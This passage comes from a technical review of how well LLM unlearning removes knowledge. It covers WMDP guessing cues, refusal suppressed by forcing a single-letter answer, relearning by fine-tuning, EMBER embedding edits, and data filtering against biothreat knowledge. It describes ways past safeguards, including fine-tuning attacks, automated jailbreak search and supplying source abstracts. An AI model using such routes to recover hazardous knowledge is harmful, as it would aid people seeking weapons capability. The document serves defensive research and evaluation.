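An unlearned model that scores 45% appears to know 27% of the answers if 25% can be guessed from the wording alone, but only 8% if 40% can. These estimates assume that the model is no more likely to know the guessable answers than the others.

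A score near 25% may also mean that a model has lost more than facts. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, which acts on activations much as RMU does, lowered the biology score of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3%. If a model of that size without the relevant knowledge scores about 40%, Zephyr probably lost something else too, which may have been the ability to compare the options. That would be expected if the method scrambles activations whenever hazardous terms appear. The comparison is rough because Zephyr and the filtered models were trained differently.

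O'Brien and colleagues' results also support this. They also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. These models scored slightly lower than the filtered models on multiple choice, but slightly higher when the test didn't show the options. So the lower multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily mean that circuit breaking left less knowledge in the model.

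### Questions outside the forget corpus

An answer may also survive because the forget set never covered it. Li and colleagues supplied a forget corpus for biology, made of papers used to write the questions, and one for cybersecurity, made of relevant documents from GitHub. To check how well each corpus matches the test, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched it for words of seven or more letters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

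Many of these matches are weak evidence that the corpus teaches what a question tests. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that the corpus taught something relevant in one. In another, the question was about the checksum a short program prints, but the corpus contained the word "checksum" only in an error message. They estimate that the corpus teaches something relevant to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are too few to support so narrow a range, since one in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about 70%. They didn't inspect any biology matches.

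A further problem is that the checksum question requires the model to work through the program rather than recall a stored fact, so unlearning could lower the score on such a question only by damaging the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues intended unlearning to generalise from a limited sample of text, so partial coverage isn't a flaw in itself. But when a model still answers a question that the corpus doesn't cover, the removal may have been too narrow, and the model need not have recovered anything from the wording.

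### Asking for a single letter

Instructing a model to answer with a letter can change whether it answers or refuses. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice WMDP questions with open-ended versions in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with about 8 billion parameters. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even when they usually refused its open-ended version. They answered the multiple-choice versions of those usually refused questions about as accurately as questions they never refused.

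Llama refused less mainly because of the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than because of the options. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't". With only the question and options, that probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

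Part of that fall is expected, because an instruction to write only a letter from A to D makes any other way of starting the answer less likely. Llama's activations provide better evidence. On questions the model usually refused, the open-ended version produced activations about three times as closely aligned with a direction associated with refusal as the multiple-choice version did. The difference was much smaller in Qwen.

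These models hadn't undergone unlearning, but the finding matters for methods that teach a model to refuse. Such a model can seem to have forgotten something on an open-ended test, then seem to recover it on a multiple-choice test that asks for a letter. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, refusal tuning had far less effect on multiple choice than on plain questions. If their prompts demanded a letter, that instruction may have contributed to the gap.

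### Better tests

The easiest remedy is to measure how often simple rules pick the right answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) defines several for questions about videos, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest or shortest option, or the one least like the others. These rules don't require a model, but they miss cues that depend on understanding language. On the LibFuzzer question, the shared-words rule produces a three-way tie because the right answer and two wrong ones share only "the" and "of" with the question. The longest-option rule picks a wrong answer because the right one is the shortest of the four.

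A language model that sees only the options can catch subtler cues, but it may also use real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) tries to separate cues from knowledge by having three models choose an answer from the options and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. O'Brien and colleagues didn't make this distinction, so their 405 questions probably include some that the three models answered from knowledge.

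Testers can then remove the flagged questions. The 868 questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept are a better test than the full set, but they still contain any cue that at least one of the three models missed. Cues can be predictable. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites a decision tree, a very simple kind of classifier, that scored almost 80% on a test of truthfulness without reading the questions.

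Sondej and Yang filtered WMDP differently, keeping only questions with short answers and dropping options like "all of the above". After unlearning the facts, they briefly trained the model on other facts from the same field. They then compared 21 cybersecurity questions on which accuracy rose and 7 on which it didn't. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 (52%) and 1 of the 7 (14%). These numbers are small, so they are only weak evidence that some of the apparent recovery was guessing.

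Adding answer options lowers the score expected from random guessing. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) reports that near-perfect scores with a few options often fall when there are 100. But the paper attributes the fall mainly to the difficulty of telling similar options apart, so a model that knows a fact only roughly could also fail. Some models also began choosing by position when they became unsure.

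Another approach is to hide the options. O'Brien and colleagues calculated the probability of each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and took the highest. With the options hidden, the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, close to chance, and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. The filtered models scored 34% to 37% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, which is good evidence that they owed much of that score to comparing options. But the test had to leave out 197 questions that make no sense without their options, and the unfiltered model's low score makes it harder to detect that knowledge was removed.

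Fully open-ended questions need more adaptation. Epifantsev and colleagues had to reword 31% of the biology questions and 43% of the chemistry questions. Testers must also distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that doesn't know the answer. Open-ended questions can also miss knowledge that a model can recognise but no longer produce. Sondej and Yang found that directly lowering the score of the answer's tokens stopped a model from stating an answer but not from picking it out of a list. They consider recognising an answer much less harmful than stating it. Removing the options doesn't help when the cue is in the question, as it is with Jean Marais.

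The most direct remedy is to give the same test to a model that never trained on the material, which measures how often guessing succeeds. Skow and colleagues' measure of residual access already includes such a model. This comparison model also needs to be as familiar with the test format as the model being tested. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with multiple choice doesn't explain the gap between them.

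Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model just to obtain a reference model. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total, for models far smaller than the leading ones. A cheaper reference model may already have learned some of the material it is supposed to lack. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a reference model that had skipped the Harry Potter forget set still scored 0.289 on questions about it, compared with 0.594 for the model that had trained on it. But they list Llama 2 as the starting point for both models, and it had already learned about Harry Potter, so the 0.289 could reflect that knowledge as well as guesses.

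Comparison with a reference model can also reveal knowledge behind a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues asked several models for the birth date of a fictional author born on 9 June 1951. The reference model, which had never seen the author, answered 12 August 1971. Models unlearned with NPO and with SHRED, Hu and colleagues' own method, gave wrong days in April and March but the correct year, which nothing in the question suggests. The researchers counted both answers as forgotten.

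## Relearning tests and the knowledge left in token embeddings

A model can answer every question about a topic wrongly and still have the facts in its weights. To check, researchers fine-tune the model briefly and see whether the facts come back. But fine-tuning can also teach the model those facts again. If researchers train an unlearned model on a page that names Ron and Hermione, a correct answer about them afterwards may come from that page. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

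### Training on some facts and testing others

The test starts with a random split of the forget set into two parts, T and V. The developer applies unlearning to both. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. The facts have to be independent, so that nobody could work out V from T. For example, knowing the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. Fine-tuning on T can undo a general suppression of such answers, but it can't teach the model the dates in V, because T doesn't contain them. If accuracy on V recovers, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

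Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of information. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

which means that the final weights give no clue to the answer. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so accuracy on V after retraining serves as a substitute. High accuracy shows that information remained. Low accuracy is weaker evidence of removal, because a different method might still recover the facts.

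Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3: gradient difference, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, questions from the MMLU exam, and WMDP questions from which they had removed near-duplicates. They unlearned plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their main results cover models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. They report

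$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

Both models get the same retraining because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Most of the information had survived, though the rate slightly overstates how much because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

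Deeb and Roger also checked whether training on T alone would teach a model the facts in V. They invented people with random birth years and trained an ordinary Llama 3 on T. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance. They then taught other models all of the birth years and unlearned them. The recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which is close to the lowest rate that guessing allows. An earlier version of this experiment had shown recovery, but it listed some names twice with different birth years, and the result changed when the researchers removed the duplicates. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more shallowly than pretraining does. If so, many unlearning experiments on invented authors overstate how thoroughly unlearning would remove facts learned in pretraining.

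The test could miss facts that the model suppresses one by one, because lifting the suppression on T might then do nothing for V. To check this, Deeb and Roger trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge was certainly still there. The model scored 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on others of the same kind, which shows that it was suppressing particular people's birthdays. Retraining on T brought accuracy back to 83%. This suggests that the test can detect facts suppressed individually, but all the suppression was in the same layers, and the test might still fail if each fact were suppressed in a different place.

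We also can't tell from a high recovery rate what brought the facts back. In the set of dates, every question starts with the same words, so T and V have the same form as well as the same kind of content.

An older test measures how long a model takes to relearn the removed material. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would need. Slow relearning also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and further training then made them stop using some of its rules. The longer that training lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the rules. But relearning began to slow while linear probes could still read the networks' representations almost perfectly. The networks still represented the rules, but the further training had made the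 rules less and less probable, and reversing that took more steps.

### Where pruned concepts return

Models may recover quickly because other parts of the model take over. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small models to label names in news text, then zeroed the half of each model's neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 (1 is perfect). After two passes through the training data, it had risen to 0.915.

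Before the pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the largest share of place-name neurons, at 22.1%. After retraining, its share was 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20.1%. Neurons that came to respond to place names had often responded to related words before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well. Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, though they caution that the relationship is loose.

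This experiment shows where a model represents a relearned concept, but not whether any knowledge survived the pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the models could have learned the task from scratch. Retraining took two passes, which isn't remarkably fast given that the original fine-tuning took only three.

The findings are also less consistent in the other models. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the chosen neurons can't have been especially important there. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the last layer's share in the unpruned DistilGPT2, 25.8% in one comparison and 7.0% in another, perhaps because the columns were swapped. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. The move to earlier layers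 is therefore clear only in DistilBERT.

### Fine-tuning that reverses the erasure

Another explanation is that unlearning changes the model so little that almost any further training can undo it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in two-layer networks small enough to inspect directly. Each network learned to recognise whether an input satisfied any clause of a logical formula, such as one requiring that variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 all be true. Each clause represents a concept, and the first layer's weights show which variables belong to it.

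The researchers erased one or two clauses and fine-tuned the network again. They defined recovery time as the training needed before the network recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied an erased clause. The table gives the median recovery time, in passes through the data, for formulas whose clauses shared no variables. The researchers stopped training after 60 passes.

| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on other clauses only |
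|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | No run recovered |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause. The new network needed 17 passes to learn the clause, which is roughly how long learning from scratch takes, because it had never learned the clause before. Networks that had the clause erased by the other two methods needed about half as long, and many recovered it without seeing any examples of it.

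Gradient ascent and task vectors had barely moved the weights. Kodama and colleagues then calculated how much of the weights' movement during recovery lay along the line of the erasure, where 1 means all of it. The average was between 0.91 and 1.00 after task-vector erasure and between 0.71 and 1.00 after gradient ascent. Random movement would score about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of this size. The measure doesn't distinguish forwards from backwards, but since the clauses came back, the weights had presumably moved back along the same line.

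These two-layer networks have no tokens, spelling or phrasing, so a removal can be easy to reverse even without surface form. But this result may not generalize well to language models.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found a related pattern in Llama 3.1. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in the activations by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Let h_o, h_u and h_r be the activations in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. The share of the change along direction v_k that relearning reverses is

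$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The smaller changes along minor directions were more likely to last. The researchers derive an approximate rule for this:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t}$$

Here σ_k² is the variance along the direction, t is the amount of relearning and c is a constant. If cσ_k²t is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change along it, but only 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear and assumes that the relearning text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

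If the rule is right, unlearning should last longer when it acts on the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing the average activation and the top few directions before calculating the unlearning loss. With RMU on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, this barely lowered accuracy after relearning, from 54.6% to 53.9%. With a stronger method based on work by Sondej and Yang, it lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 31.6%. Removing the same number of middle-ranked directions gave 36.9%, and removing random ones gave 37.6%, so the choice of directions mattered. On the biology questions, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 26.4%, close to guessing.

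The paper puts more weight on the gap between accuracy before and after relearning, which shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cybersecurity questions. That exaggerates the improvement, because the comparison model started at 20.2%, below chance, and almost five points of its rise could be a return to chance. The theory also doesn't explain why removing the top directions but not the average activation raised biology accuracy after relearning to 35.4%, a worse result than removing nothing.

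### Sentence form as a cause of recovery

Neither study identifies what the easily reversed changes represent. They may represent the phrasing that the forgotten examples share. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested this with a Llama 2 model that had unlearned facts about invented authors. The test questions asked for these authors' full names, such as the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date in 1956. The researchers then fine-tuned the model either on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions in the same form as the test questions that asked for different authors' full names.

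The questions with the same form restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions with the same form brought names back quickly, while the set about the same authors restored none, even though it contained the answers. One example in that set states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The set with the same form contained none of the forgotten names, so the model must have recovered them from its own weights.

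According to the paper, unlearning suppressed the wrong words. The answers all began with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning reduced the probability of those standard words more than that of the names. Fine-tuning on text of the same form made the standard words likely again, and the names followed. When the researchers reworded the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, the standard words and the names became unlikely to about the same degree. With enough unlearning on the reworded questions, no names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge.

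The rewording result is the best evidence so far that surface form affects relearning, because rewording changes little besides form. The comparison between the two fine-tuning sets is weaker evidence, because the set with the same form also trained the model to answer with a person's full name, which might have helped regardless of phrasing.

Surface form doesn't explain every recovery. In the Harry Potter tests, fine-tuning on the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" restored forgotten answers about as well as fine-tuning on text about Harry Potter. The paper notes that both texts were about equally similar in form to the target questions, scoring 0.18 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that scale is based on the number of character changes needed to turn one string into another, and scores this low may reflect little more than a shared alphabet. If unlearning made only a shallow change that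 any training can disturb, as in Kodama's small networks, that would explain the result at least as well.

### EMBER and the embedding table

The explanations so far concern changes in the model's layers, but Suslik and colleagues study its token embeddings. Most erasure methods edit the MLPs and leave the embedding table unchanged, and the researchers suspect that the knowledge left there helps the model relearn erased concepts. Their method, EMBER, edits the table one concept at a time.

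They begin with 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about the concept and 300 from Wikipedia in general. They then take three steps:

1. They collect the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences in a matrix E and look for two matrices whose product approximates it, Eᵀ ≈ ZY. Each column zᵢ of Z is a direction that several tokens share, called a feature. The number Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. For each feature they keep only the largest 1% of these numbers, so that it belongs to just a few tokens.
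2. They select the features that belong to the concept, using a ratio:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\text{average of }|Y_{i,t}|\text{ over tokens found only in the concept sentences}}{\text{average of }|Y_{i,t}|\text{ over tokens found only in the general sentences}}$$

   They keep features with a ratio above 2, and a language model then checks whether each feature's tokens fit the concept. Between one and seven features remain.
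3. They subtract the selected features, F, from the embeddings of the concept's tokens:

$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

For Harry Potter in Google's Gemma 2, only one feature remained, and it covered names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hermione. EMBER changed at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma and 174 in Llama 3.1, out of vocabularies of more than 100,000.

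With δ = 1, the formula removes exactly the amount of the concept that the factorization found. The researchers tried values up to 200, and the effect on concept accuracy grew rapidly until δ was around 50. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" contains 0.8 of the Potter feature, δ = 1 reduces that amount to zero, while δ = 50 changes it to 0.8 − 40 = −39.2, a large signal in the opposite direction.

### What the embedding edit does by itself

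Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, including baseball and the Second World War. They compared it with two simpler edits to the same tokens. One replaced each embedding with the average embedding of the vocabulary, and the other added random noise. The table gives the percentage of questions about the concept that each model answered correctly. A model that guessed at random would average 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

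| Edit | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open-ended | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 67.1 | 73.3 | 52.3 |
| EMBER | 45.8 | 35.8 | 49.4 | 25.3 |
| Average embedding | 69.6 | 40.9 | 62.8 | 29.6 |
| Noise | 76.9 | 47.4 | 62.2 | 30.7 |

EMBER lowers accuracy the most in every column, so the direction of the edit matters. It beats the average embedding by a wide margin on multiple choice, which the researchers had used to tune it, but by only four or five points on open-ended questions.

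They conclude that EMBER works better because it removes the part of each embedding specific to the concept. The comparison with the average embedding makes this doubtful. Replacing every edited token with the same vector removes all the information about which of those tokens the prompt contained, so EMBER couldn't do better if it worked only by removing information. Its extra effect probably comes from how later layers process the altered vectors, which may cause more errors than a neutral vector does.

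Some of the edited models' answers fit this reading. After the full version of the method had erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the researchers asked "Who is Hermione?" The model responded with a request for more context and a comment that "Who is" was a very general question, as though the name were missing from the prompt. But the edit doesn't always have this effect. The same model still answered correctly about Prince Harry, although "Harry" was one of the edited tokens.

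### Accuracy after relearning

For the relearning test, Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned each erased model on paragraphs about the concept, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. A paragraph can still help with a question without stating the answer, so this is a weaker safeguard than Deeb and Roger's use of independent facts. Suslik and colleagues also did not compare the erased models with one that had never learned the concept.

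They combined EMBER with RMU and with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress features that are active on text about the concept. Their full method instead combines EMBER with a similar factorization of the MLP activations, which they use to edit the MLP weights directly. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, averaged over the 18 concepts.

| Model | Method | After erasure | After relearning | Points regained |
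|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 47 |
| Llama | RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 25 |
| Llama | CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 39 |
| Llama | CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 25 |
| Llama | Full method | 29.1 | 35 | 6 |
| Gemma | RMU | 43.4 | 56 | 13 |
| Gemma | RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 47 | 17 |
| Gemma | CRISP | 32.9 | 55 | 22 |
| Gemma | CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 42 | 13 |
| Gemma | Full method | 37.7 | 44 | 6 |

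Accuracy after relearning is lower with EMBER in every pair, and the full method's 35% on Llama is half of RMU's 70%. This figure is the one that matters if the only goal is for the model to know less at the end, but it combines how much the erasure removed with how much came back. On Llama, adding EMBER to RMU nearly halves the points regained from almost the same starting accuracy, which is a gain in robustness. On Gemma, RMU regains more points with EMBER than without it, and ends lower only because it started almost 14 points lower.

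### Testing the causal claim

Suslik and colleagues conclude that robust erasure requires editing the embeddings. If they are right, their full method should lose its resistance to relearning when the embedding edit is removed. They compared the method with and without that edit on five concepts, using five random seeds. The table shows the points regained, calculated from their averages.

| Method | Llama, without EMBER | Llama, with EMBER | Gemma, without EMBER | Gemma, with EMBER |
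|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.9 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| CRISP | 41.6 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.6 |
| MLP factorization | 9.2 | 8.9 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

With the MLP factorization, accuracy recovers about as little during relearning without the embedding edit, EMBER, as with it. On Llama, it rose from 45.0% to 54.2% without EMBER and from 31.9% to 40.8% with it. EMBER made the initial erasure about 13 points deeper, but the full method's resistance to relearning must come mainly from how it edits the MLPs. The researchers similarly write that methods which locate and edit specific weights seem inherently more resistant than those based on fine-tuning.

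EMBER does make a large difference to RMU and CRISP on Llama, possibly because those methods alone leave information in the embeddings. But the researchers chose new settings for RMU and CRISP when they added EMBER, so the combined versions may differ in how strongly they change the layers. The distorted embeddings may also slow relearning because they are far from their original values, much as longer suppression slowed it in the artificial grammar. Combining RMU with the average-embedding or noise edit would have shown whether any disruption of those tokens has the same effect, but the researchers didn't try this.

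A study of speech recognition shows what a more direct test could look like. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained models on one language and then switched them to another to mimic the experience of children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, the models' accuracy on German fell to about their score on scrambled audio. But when retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. The second comparison shows that the advantage came from German in particular.

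Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the German–French models and the French-only ones. Swapping the lowest layers reduced the head start the most, which is good evidence that those layers held much of the useful trace. A similar test for EMBER would give an RMU model embeddings from a model that had never learned the concept and see whether it relearned more slowly. The speech result makes it more plausible that low-level parts of a language model could help it relearn. But the speech models processed sound instead of looking up tokens, and they lost German through ordinary training on French rather than deliberate erasure.

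### Limits of editing embeddings

EMBER is tied to surface form by design because it edits the embeddings of particular tokens. Used alone, it leaves the model's layers unchanged, so the model should still be able to answer a question that describes Harry Potter without any of the edited tokens. The researchers chose tokens from English text and acknowledge that the edit wouldn't suppress the same concept in prompts that express it with another language's tokens. Combining EMBER with an MLP edit may reduce this problem, but they tested only English.

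The results also depended on the question format. Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP raised accuracy on open-ended questions, for example from 4.8% to 10.8% for CRISP on Llama, still far below the original 67.1%. Most methods transferred poorly to multiple choice when tuned on open-ended questions instead. On eight concepts, the MLP factorization without EMBER left Llama with 38.2% accuracy on multiple choice when tuned for that format, but 65.3% when tuned for open-ended questions. RMU was the exception and scored about the same either way.

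Another limit applies to models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma, which normally use one table both to read tokens and to score next tokens. EMBER edits only the input side because even small changes to the output side badly damaged the generated text. The original vectors remain in the model, so the researchers acknowledge that a knowledgeable attacker could use them to get around the edit. This limit doesn't apply to Llama 3.1, which has separate tables.

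The edit can also damage harmless uses of a word, especially one that rarely occurs outside the concept. After the full method had erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it described a style of music when asked to define romance and repeated words in a loop when asked for a romantic film. Methods that don't edit the embeddings also tended to fail on words closely tied to the concept, so EMBER isn't the only cause.

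## What this means for removing dangerous knowledge

How well removing dangerous knowledge works depends on what the user can do. Someone typing into a chat window can only change the prompt. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model, and someone whose model can search the web can supply the missing facts along with the question.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) matches each kind of threat to the depth of removal it calls for. For a copyrighted novel, the model only has to stop reproducing the text. For hazardous knowledge, the survey requires a model equivalent to one retrained without the material, which none of the methods it reviewed achieves.

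### Users who can only send text

The main weakness in removing dangerous knowledge is that a removal may work only for certain wordings. Users can easily reword or translate a question and keep trying until a version works. A removal that fails only in native-script Hindi, like the one Skow and colleagues found, will pass most of a developer's own tests.

Recomputation is easier to detect. If later layers rebuild an erased concept, the model may answer even a plainly worded question, so an ordinary test should reveal the failure. Guessing mostly misleads the tester. A model that answers by picking the longest of four options is little help to an attacker, who doesn't have a list containing the right answer.

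According to Shankar and colleagues, suppressing a model's answers is enough against casual questioning but not against someone who runs an automated search for prompts that get around the suppression. O'Brien and colleagues tried one such search and a simpler attack that puts 16 worked examples before the question. They tested both on models trained on filtered data and on models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. The filtered models resisted the automated search better on average, while circuit breaking worked better against the worked examples.

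A developer who hosts the model can also run classifiers that check questions and answers. But Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that low-effort jailbreaks get past those too.

### Vocabulary shared with ordinary science

When a removal misses some wordings of a dangerous topic, widening it to cover every wording can also remove legitimate knowledge, because dangerous topics have few words of their own. Vaccine laboratories and weapons programmes both write about viral assembly, chemical plants handle compounds that are also precursors to poisons, and security teams and attackers describe the same software flaws.

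O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist shows the problem. They had a language model extract terms from papers closely related to biological threats, which gave 6,178 entries. "Filoviruses" is on the list, but so are "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". In a test on papers and web pages, flagging every document with at least two listed terms caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the flagged documents were about something else. The test set contained far more biology than the web does, so that share will be different in real training data.

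A classifier that reads the documents flagged by a blocklist can clear many of them, but someone has to choose its threshold. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and adding a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut that to 0.94%. Using only the blocklist loses a lot of ordinary biology, while adding the classifier may let through a dangerous passage in unfamiliar wording.

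Unlearning has a similar problem inside the model. Sondej and Yang compared the weight changes that would unlearn different facts. By this measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of what the model represents while reading the first sentence isn't specific to France, so an update based on those representations also affects other capitals.

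This damage may also make unlearning easier to reverse. Across 50 runs, Sondej and Yang found that fine-tuning did not bring back what a model had forgotten before its general loss rose by 0.1%, but usually brought back what it forgot later. They suggest that an attacker's fine-tuning repairs the shared representations, even if the training text contains none of the forgotten facts.

Their remedy filters the weight update. For an MLP matrix with input activation a and output gradient g, the ordinary update is proportional to g aᵀ. Before multiplying, they remove from both a and g the directions common across the text, using the same kind of projection as in simple concept erasure. In Llama 3.1, this lowered accuracy after an attack by over 30 times as much as the best competing method did, with about a thirtieth of the general damage. This is the best evidence here that unlearning can become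 more selective. But the attacker trained on facts other than those in the test, which is a weaker attack than training on the hazardous material itself. The method also worked from three sentences per test question, so the result doesn't show that a developer could cover a whole field this way.

### Users who hold the weights

A user who has the weights can switch off a steering vector, delete a gate that screens questions, or fine-tune the model, so they don't need to find a wording that the developer missed. Recomputation matters more than wording here, because fine-tuning can strengthen any remaining path from the tokens to the concept. The EMBER experiments suggest that token embeddings can be part of such a path, although much relearning may not depend on surface form.

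The alternative is to never teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering the training data, and every model, filtered or not, trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text, it sent flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used.

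| Training data | WMDP biology | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models score higher in the first column partly because some WMDP questions can be guessed. The weak filter barely lowered scores on the general tests, but these tests are broad and could miss damage to the models' knowledge of specialised biology that shares the blocklist's vocabulary.

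O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP forget corpus, 24,453 papers on subjects close to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' biothreat scores.

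This is a large improvement, but the barrier is still modest. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That expense would deter an amateur more than a state or a well-funded group.

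Filtering also depends on surface form, because the filter has to recognise dangerous text by how it is written. Nearly all of O'Brien and colleagues' examples were scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles before training the classifier. Even so, the classifier only saw documents that contained at least two terms from a list. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from scraps of it in English web pages. A large model could likewise learn from a few overlooked passages something its developer meant to leave out.

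### Models that can search or read documents

If the prompt contains the answer, the model can take it from there and needs none of the three ways around a removal. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

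Filtering can't prevent this, because a model that knows English and ordinary biology can understand a paper it has never seen. The model may be able to answer some questions just by using token heads to copy a name from the abstract.

Filtered models that also underwent circuit breaking usually failed to answer even when given the abstract, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. This is a reason to use both methods. However, no model resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

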